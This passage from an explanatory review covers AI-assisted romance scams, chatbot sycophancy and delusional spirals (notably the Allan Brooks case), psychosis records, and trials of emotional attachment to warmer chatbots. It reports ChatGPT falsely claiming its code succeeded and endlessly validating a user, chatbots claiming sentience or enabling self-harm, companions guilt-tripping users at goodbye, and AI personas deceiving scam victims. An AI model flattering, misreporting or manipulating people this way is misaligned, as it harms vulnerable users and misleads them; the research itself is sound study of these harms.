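Other features of the trial probably made both partners more successful than they would have been outside it. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, which would have made an app seem safe, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money. The researchers also required participants to chat every day. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The success rates fall to about 31 percent for the AI and 13 percent for the human when everyone who enrolled is counted.

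Other limits may make the trial understate the risk. Gressel and colleagues argue that university participants are probably harder to fool than the people scammers look for, and the models used in the trial are now old. The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI can pass as a friend for a week and get some people to do a small favour, but poor evidence of how many would hand over their savings.

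The study also cannot show that the week spent building trust caused anyone to comply, because no group got the request on the first day. The main evidence that building trust first works better is that criminal organisations spend weeks or months on it, which they would be unlikely to do if asking immediately worked as well.

### Why the relationship can succeed where covert arguments failed

A romance scam differs from covert political persuasion in more than trust, because the relationship itself gives the victim a reason to agree. Someone who would ignore a stranger's investment advice might follow it to please a partner. Users of the covert chatbot also had some trust in it before it began to argue, but they knew it as a tool for everyday jobs, which gave them little reason to change their minds about basic income.

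One victim told Gressel and colleagues that she had refused for a long time to invest with a man she met online, because it seemed risky. He praised her caution, then asked her to help manage his account and talked about moving to the same city and building a life together. She said she "fell into the trap gradually". She could help with his account while still believing that investing was risky, so he did not have to persuade her otherwise.

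A scammer also needs the influence to last only until the target pays. Much of a persuasive conversation's effect on political opinion disappears within weeks, but a victim who regrets a transfer the next morning has still lost the money. A company running an everyday assistant has to keep its customers, and the covert chatbot's users became slightly less willing to keep using it. The Date Bait scammers blocked their victims on Telegram after taking as much as they could.

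These differences make it risky to apply the results of one kind of influence to the other. People may still be vulnerable to a false friend even though covert arguments had a weak effect. The trial in which a false friend got people to install an app did not test whether it could also change their politics.

### Staff, costs and losses

Real scams still involve many people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87 percent did the text-based work of finding targets and building trust. AI could plausibly take over much of that work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their wording and draft replies.

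None of the insiders described an AI running a whole relationship, and they said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. By April 2026, at least one dating-app operator was automating conversations on a large scale, although it was selling chat rather than preparing people for a large investment. In the compounds, senior staff took over when it was time to take the money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

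Human labour also limits how many people scammers pursue. Insiders said they dropped targets who had little money, replied slowly or kept expressing doubts, and concentrated on people who seemed lonely and trusting. If AI makes each conversation cheap enough, scammers will have less reason to drop anyone. But they would still have to pay for ads and accounts, and most people would probably never reply, as Chen and colleagues found when they advertised their chatbot.

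A scam can be profitable with a very low success rate because each victim may lose so much. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, an average of about $40,000 per complaint. If a scammer contacted 10,000 people and one in a thousand (an invented rate) lost that amount, the scam would bring in $400,000 and make a profit as long as finding and keeping each target cost less than $40 on average. A political campaign that changed ten votes among 10,000 people would have achieved very little.

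The FBI's figures do not show how much of the $893 million lost to AI-driven scams was lost through long private chats. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the AI category includes business email fraud and employment scams as well as romance and investment scams. For 2025, IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, recorded losses of $929 million from confidence and romance scams and $8.6 billion from investment fraud, with or without AI. A romance scam that ends in a fake investment could fall under either heading. These totals show that scams aimed at individuals can cost them a lot of money, but not how much AI adds to the losses.

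Investigators are also likely to miss many of these scams. Anthropic found that the instructions behind the fake dating personas looked like ordinary role-play, and that no single conversation revealed the deception. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance-scam conversations. The filters flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment. Private scams also leave no public trail, unlike LKM's articles, and victims may be too embarrassed to report them.

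## Delusions that grow in long conversations with an agreeable chatbot

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from a town near Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He had developed it with ChatGPT over about three weeks. He had raised the subject himself, and nobody had targeted him or was trying to deceive him, as a romance scammer would.

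Brooks later gave journalists his entire chat history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that he talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. He wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

Brooks began the conversation by asking about pi, after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the replies turned from mostly accurate to flattering. That night Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees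 who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

Over the following days, ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and told Brooks that it could crack standard encryption. It had written some real code for this, but when the code made little progress, it falsely reported success. At its urging, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency and other bodies. Hardly anyone replied, and ChatGPT told him the silence showed how serious his findings were. It also told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him. The reporters asked the mathematician Terence Tao to assess the theory, and he said that it blurred precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

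### Why his doubts did not protect him

Brooks was not especially gullible. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. These checks could not help much because he was asking the same chatbot that had made the claims.

Milton's (2026) Toronto Life feature, *Man vs. Machine*, reports that Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks passed this on to ChatGPT, it explained at length why he did not have delusions of grandeur and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Some of the encouragement came from his friends, who were less sceptical. One texted him, "You might be onto something!"

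Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped end Brooks's delusion, although it had failed to do so the first time. When Brooks first described the theory to Gemini, it replied that if the theory worked, he would be a genius of almost unprecedented ability. A week or so later, he started a new chat and asked neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance it was real was close to zero. Brooks then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT said the discovery was false.

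DT Next says Gemini answered as it did because it got the whole story at once, without the long build-up. The reporters tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation, and both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini's first answer was flattering, which suggests that the wording of the question also mattered.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of Brooks's ChatGPT conversations, which had more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with him in 86 percent of its messages and told him he was unique in 91 percent. Brooks is suing OpenAI. The company called his experience "heartbreaking" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

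### The chat logs of 19 people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for common patterns in the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some participants responded to a survey that the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps to run, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions.

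The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In about half of the conversations, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and in about half, the user discussed whether the AI was sentient. Two participants account for almost half of all the messages.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A Gemini model then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. These are the results for some of the chatbots' behaviour:

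| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages |
|---|---|
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% |
| Said that others admired the user, or would | 3.6% |

The paper also says that more than 70 percent of chatbot messages were sycophantic in one passage, and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures count messages that restate the user's words, which a good therapist also does, so the 37.5 percent figure is a better guide to flattery.

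All these rates may be too high. The researchers checked the Gemini model's labels against their own judgement, partly on 280 randomly drawn examples. The model labelled 49 of them as showing the behaviour in question, but a majority of the human raters saw it in only 25. The error also varied a lot between codes. The team did not code the logs of people who came to no harm, so the study can't show whether the chatbots flattered these 19 users more than they flatter everyone else.

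In the logs, user and chatbot built up the beliefs together. When a user expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot became 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and they tended to be longer after the chatbot claimed sentience or told users that their ideas had grand significance. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both prompted such messages and talked for longer. The analysis can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

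The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Two researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about harming others. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 percent of the messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10 percent. They discouraged violence after only 17 percent of the messages about harming others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, a third of cases in one place and 17 percent in another. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

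### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether bad reasoning is needed to explain these users' delusions, using a mathematical model of a user who never makes a reasoning error. This user is a Bayesian reasoner, meaning she changes her confidence by exactly as much as the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about where it came from.

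The user wants to know whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 percent for each. In the simulations it is always safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 percent confident that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a three in five chance of pointing towards the truth and a two in five chance of pointing away from it.
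3. The chatbot replies. With probability π, which here stands for its degree of sycophancy, it gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it reports one of its two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot always reports a real fact at random.

A fact suggesting danger is one and a half times as likely to turn up if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe, so each such reply counts as 3:2 evidence. The user multiplies her odds by 1.5 every time she gets one:

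**odds after n supporting replies = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ**

| Supporting replies in a row | Odds that the vaccine is dangerous | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99% |

No single reply is strong evidence, but ten of them raise her confidence from 50 percent to about 98 percent. She calculates correctly but wrongly counts the replies as ten independent facts, when the chatbot was choosing them to suit what she had said.

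Once a user is 60 percent confident in a false view, she voices it more often than the true one, so a sycophantic chatbot supports it more often, which raises her confidence further. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. If she had happened to voice the true view early on, the same feedback loop would have made her confident in that view instead.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy (π) and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate was clearly higher at π = 0.1 and reached half of all conversations at π = 1, where the replies carry no information about the truth. A chatbot that made up facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often than the sycophantic one at every π above zero. Agreeing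 with the user therefore did harm beyond that of the false statements.

### A truthful chatbot and a suspicious user

If the chatbot can report only real facts, spirals become rarer but don't disappear, because it can still choose which facts to mention. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact supporting it 40 percent of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot chooses between two facts, far fewer than a real chatbot has. It can support her view whenever at least one of them does, which is 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). By the same arithmetic, most of its replies will support the false claim once she is more than about 71 percent sure of it.

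Chandra and colleagues then had the user suspect that the chatbot might be flattering her. She started with no idea how sycophantic it was and estimated this from its replies. This also made spirals much rarer. When the chatbot was very sycophantic, she could tell and learned to ignore it. A moderately sycophantic one, with π between 0.1 and 0.5, still misled her more often than an impartial one did.

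Combining the two remedies did not solve the problem either. When the user was suspicious, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to spot. Brooks's experience fits the finding that suspicion gives incomplete protection. He once told ChatGPT that it had become a "hype man", and he carried on even after it agreed.

The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a spiral, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens to real people, partly because it is hard to choose a realistic value for π. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70 percent from a benchmark called SycEval. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a different figure from the same benchmark, in which models dropped a correct answer to agree with a mistaken user in about 15 percent of cases. The model produces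 some spirals at either level, but many more at the higher one.

The simulated user also has no one else to ask. A real person can consult a doctor, a friend or a second chatbot, and any of them could interrupt the loop, as Gemini eventually did for Brooks. The model is therefore most relevant to people who have withdrawn from others, or whose belief is too technical for the people around them to judge.

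### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement strengthens people's belief that they were right in a quarrel. This is a more ordinary belief than a delusion, which no experiment has tried to induce. The study first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

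In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, people who got the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, and the effects were larger.

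Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. People who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written the same words, but the effect on their judgement was no weaker.

This is the best causal evidence that sycophancy changes what people believe. Unlike the covert arguments about basic income, a single conversation in which the chatbot took the user's side made a clear difference. The user cared about the subject and had agreed to discuss it.

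However, the experiments had no neutral group. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as agreement. Part of the one-point gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than agreement raising it. They also measured people's views and intentions immediately afterwards, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over weeks into something like Brooks's belief.

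### The update that OpenAI withdrew

If people prefer agreement, a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval will tend to make it more agreeable. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies on several measures of quality, and making high-scoring replies more likely. An update to GPT-4o added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

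OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

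A few expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI released the update because of those positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer the version that distorts their judgement, so asking users which version they prefer is a poor safeguard against sycophancy.

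The episode is strong evidence about what makes a chatbot sycophantic but much weaker evidence about delusions, since OpenAI published nothing on what happened to the people who used the update in those few days. The update also can't explain Brooks's case. He asked about pi on May 6, a week after OpenAI withdrew the update, so he was talking to the version that the company considered more balanced.

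ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. Earlier that year, OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on a user's previous chats, so Brooks no longer got a fresh start when he opened a new conversation. OpenAI says this memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

### How newer models respond

Later models differ widely in how they handle a user who is losing touch with reality. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His odd experiences develop into psychotic beliefs that involve the AI. In late 2025 the researchers sent 15 models the same messages in order, one for each day. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat what he described as a possible mental health problem.

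| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | Days on which it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

The other four, all older Claude models, first raised the problem between days 21 and 26. Claude Sonnet 4 never raised it, but its successor did within a week, so a company can change this behaviour considerably from one version to the next.

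The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the user's crisis and offered plenty of comfort, but never advised him to take a break from them. The four models that never recognised it became more supportive as he got worse. Sterna and colleagues think the fastest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was too quick to treat the user as ill and send him away. A person with mild symptoms might well respond by switching to a more agreeable chatbot.

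An important limit of the test is that the imaginary man follows a fixed script and gets worse whatever the chatbot tells him. The results therefore show how well models recognise a delusion, but not whether their replies would have slowed it. Each model also had only one conversation, and companies have released newer models since.

Other simulations have produced similar results. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Au Yeung and colleagues, includes a conversation in which the model refused to act as a user's soulmate and repeatedly urged the user to get emergency help. But all the models did badly when a user who was planning a cult described it as a commune or retreat. On average, models offered safety advice in only about 40 percent of the turns that called for it, and larger models were no less likely to reinforce delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a possible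 remedy: when the chatbot adapted its replies to how strongly the user's latest language suggested a delusion, such language increased much less.

### The dispute over whether chatbots cause psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The main objection to blaming chatbots for it is that the illness may come first. A person entering a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and talks for hours, and some of that talk will now be with a chatbot, so heavy use would be a symptom of the illness. Chat logs can't rule this out because they rarely show how the person was thinking and sleeping before the conversations began. A sample of 19 people who came forward because they had suffered harm also can't show how common such harm is.

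Experts disagree even about Brooks, whose history is unusually complete. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also pointed to his cannabis use, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without such problems. The therapist he began seeing in July told reporters he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither Vasan nor the therapist had examined him in May, while he held the belief.

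Psychiatry's standard manual, the DSM, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite contrary evidence. Brooks kept asking for contrary evidence and gave up his belief the day he got some from a source he trusted, which supports the therapist's view. His case also shows that a chatbot can lead someone into weeks of false belief and harmful action without making them psychotic, so the evidence for that kind of influence doesn't depend on the outcome of the medical dispute.

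Hospital records suggest that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use seemed to have made their psychosis worse.

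| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object: the delusion was about the AI | 6 |
| Catalyst: it set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But 16 of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so some of those in a first psychotic episode had already had another mental illness.

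The team also notes that 24 of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence about that model in particular, since more than half of the study period came after its release and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout. The records contain only what patients told their doctors and what the doctors chose to write down, and the researchers did not see the chats.

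A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of about 54,000 people with mental illness, according to Futurism. PsyPost reports that the notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions got worse.

Individual cases can be more revealing when doctors have the chats. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode to drugs, but the chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Even if it did not cause the illness, it could have harmed him by making him less willing to accept treatment.

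Psychiatrists who worry about chatbots mostly accept that the evidence does not prove causation, but argue that worsening an illness is serious enough. Vasan said ChatGPT had turned Brooks's "little spark" into a "full-blown fire". Østergaard, in Aarhus University's *New research*, argues that chatbots play a significant part in strengthening grandiose delusions and paranoia, and that enough is known to call them risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, so neither would be the whole cause.

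*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, takes a stricter view, concluding that the case reports can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic reinforcement, but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even worsen it. That is right about the case reports taken alone. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make worsening more plausible because they show that agreement hardens beliefs in ordinary people. However, nobody has shown the same effect on a delusion.

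The disagreement also affects diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues consider whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate condition. They note in its favour that the reported cases usually involve delusions with few hallucinations and little disorganised thinking, unlike established chronic psychotic disorders. Patients have had delusions about machines for over a century, but earlier machines did not reply or help elaborate the belief. A recognised label could also prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and help regulators track harm as they track drug side effects.

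One argument against a new diagnosis is that doctors can already record chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged a familiar illness. A new diagnosis based on news stories and a few case reports might also lead people to accept a distinct illness before anyone has shown that it exists, and the name implies an unproven cause. The team therefore prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Whichever side is right, the team recommends that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about their use of technology.

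Better evidence would come from following people over time and comparing their chats with their symptoms, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. Researchers could recruit people at high risk of psychosis before they become ill and see whether heavy chatbot use comes before or after the first symptoms.

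## Emotional attachment to chatbots and companions

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. Most of these users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than apps made for companionship.

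Some users become attached to a chatbot, seeking it out for comfort and missing it when it is unavailable. Attachment could increase a chatbot's influence by bringing users back and making them trust what it tells them. Trials show that a warm manner increases attachment and the wish for more AI company. No known study shows that attached users adopt the chatbot's opinions.

### How a bond forms

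Cheng Yu runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, China, and often worked until nearly one in the morning. She would then message Ai Rui, a chatbot character she thought of as her partner. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026), a Chinese feature on people who lost their AI partners, reports that she hid her cracked hands from other people but told Ai Rui about them. It replied with affection and a list of ways to care for her hands.

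The character was available when nobody else was awake, and it responded kindly to something she found embarrassing. Availability seems to matter for others too. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a study of Chinese companion users, found that people who used the apps more often were more attached (a standardised coefficient of 0.44). It attributes the bond to the companion's constant presence, memory of earlier conversations and customisable personality. But people who are already attached will also use an app more often, so the bond may partly explain the frequent use.

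Self-disclosure also strengthens the bond. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes experiments in which people revealed more about themselves when the AI shared more invented personal details, and felt closer to it as a result.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed companion users through four weeks with a new, generic chatbot. Those who saw more agency in the chatbot and engaged with it more became more attached to it. Their experience with earlier companions also strongly affected how they saw the new chatbot, even though it wasn't designed for companionship.

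Broadcasting can create bonds too. Listeners may feel they know a radio presenter, a one-sided relationship that psychologists call parasocial. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, points out that AI companions blur this category because they reply and adapt to the user. Most mass-posted propaganda doesn't create even a one-sided bond. Readers had no reason to feel close to LKM's invented reporters, so the agency had to win their attention again with every article, whereas an attached chatbot user comes back without an advertisement.

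Some companion apps also put pressure on people who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,161 people talked with a companion for about 15 minutes. When they said goodbye, it sent either an ordinary reply or one of five types of manipulative reply, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Chats usually end after an ordinary goodbye, so even 14 times as much engagement could be only a few messages. The participants had only just started using the companion, so this pressure can work without lasting attachment.

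### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

Three large trials followed people over several days or weeks. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran one. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The most recent, from Google DeepMind, studied chatbots that gave advice about relationships (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*).

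| Trial | People | Length | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text or voice, and the kind of topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | How warm the chatbot was, the kind of topic, and whether it had a memory |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15–20 minutes a day for five days | Whether the chatbot had personal information, and from where |

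None of the trials randomly assigned people to go without a chatbot, so they can compare different kinds of chatbot but can't show the effect of using one versus not using one.

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best test of whether warmth causes attachment. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. The team found a direction in those numbers that corresponded to "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Adding this direction made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. Written instructions could have a similar effect, but in the team's tests users could largely undo them by asking the model to change its style.

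The team made five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
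| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, so its manner caused these differences. Most are modest. Attachment peaked at a warmth of +0.5 and was lower at +1. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. Commercial chatbots may therefore be approaching the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

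The warm versions became less enjoyable with time. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet they grew sadder when each week's conversations ended, with most of the increase in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

About 23 percent of participants individually showed this pattern of wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less, which the team calls a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. This evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.025 on a test for an effect in only one direction), and a rising rating on a sadness scale falls far short of addiction. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, about one more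 in every 11 showed the pattern, with stronger evidence.

People can exaggerate their feelings in a questionnaire, so the team also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After the month, 44 percent did. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the AI, the figure was about 28 percent, calculated from the reported odds. Repeated contact probably explains some of that gap, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Politeness probably explains many of the goodbyes, since people often said goodbye to the coldest version too.

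### Heavy users and what they have in common

Fang and colleagues asked people to use GPT-4o through text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice. Some participants chose their own topics, while others got daily prompts on personal subjects, such as what they were grateful for, or on impersonal ones, such as how history shaped technology.

In the study, a more human-like chatbot did not always create more dependence. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people who used the professional voice scored 0.07 points lower than people who typed, and people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but also slightly less dependent. These differences are very small, and most participants had little dependence to begin with: the average score after the first week was 1.45, close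 to the bottom of the scale.

These results also aren't pure comparisons between the randomised groups, because the team adjusted for how long people chatted, and the voices affected how long they chatted. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 6.2 for those who used the expressive voice. The advantages of voice disappeared at longer daily use.

The finding that heavy users did worse is even weaker evidence of cause. Participants who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for their starting scores. But the participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended during the study might well have seen fewer friends and talked to the chatbot more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but trust could be a cause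 or a result of that dependence.

The trial is also a poor test of very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day during his delusion.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by OpenAI and MIT, looked at heavier users. Software searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. The team compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Even among the power users who answered a survey, only a minority considered ChatGPT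 a friend.

The two studies also show how usage data can mislead. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when people were randomly assigned to type or talk, the text conversations were more emotional. Voice probably looked more emotional on the real service because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose it. The same self-selection could explain much of the link between heavy use and loneliness.

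### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people bond more strongly with a chatbot that has information about them. Each day, participants discussed a topic with a chatbot, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. In one group, the chatbot had access to the participant's previous conversations. In the second, it had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and in the third, it had no information about the participant.

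Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to accept and act on its advice. Closeness grew at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot had information about them. Personalisation made people less receptive to advice at first, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. The group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary then warmed to its advice slightly faster than the group whose chatbot had no information, which narrowed the gap. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on most outcomes, although it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Repeated contact therefore appears to matter more than memory over a few weeks, though memories that build up over years could have a larger effect.

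However, the study did not randomise the number of sessions. Everyone had the same number, so the order of the topics or growing familiarity with the questions could have contributed to the increase in closeness over the five days.

The trial also provides some evidence that AI advice can displace human advice. After five days, people whose chatbot had no personal information, or only a memory of their conversations, were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The team suggests that a chatbot drawing on questionnaire answers feels more like a machine, and so is a less natural substitute for a friend.

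If the decline lasts, people may have fewer chances to hear that the chatbot is wrong. But the researchers measured only how comfortable people said they felt at the end of the study, not whether they later asked their friends less often.

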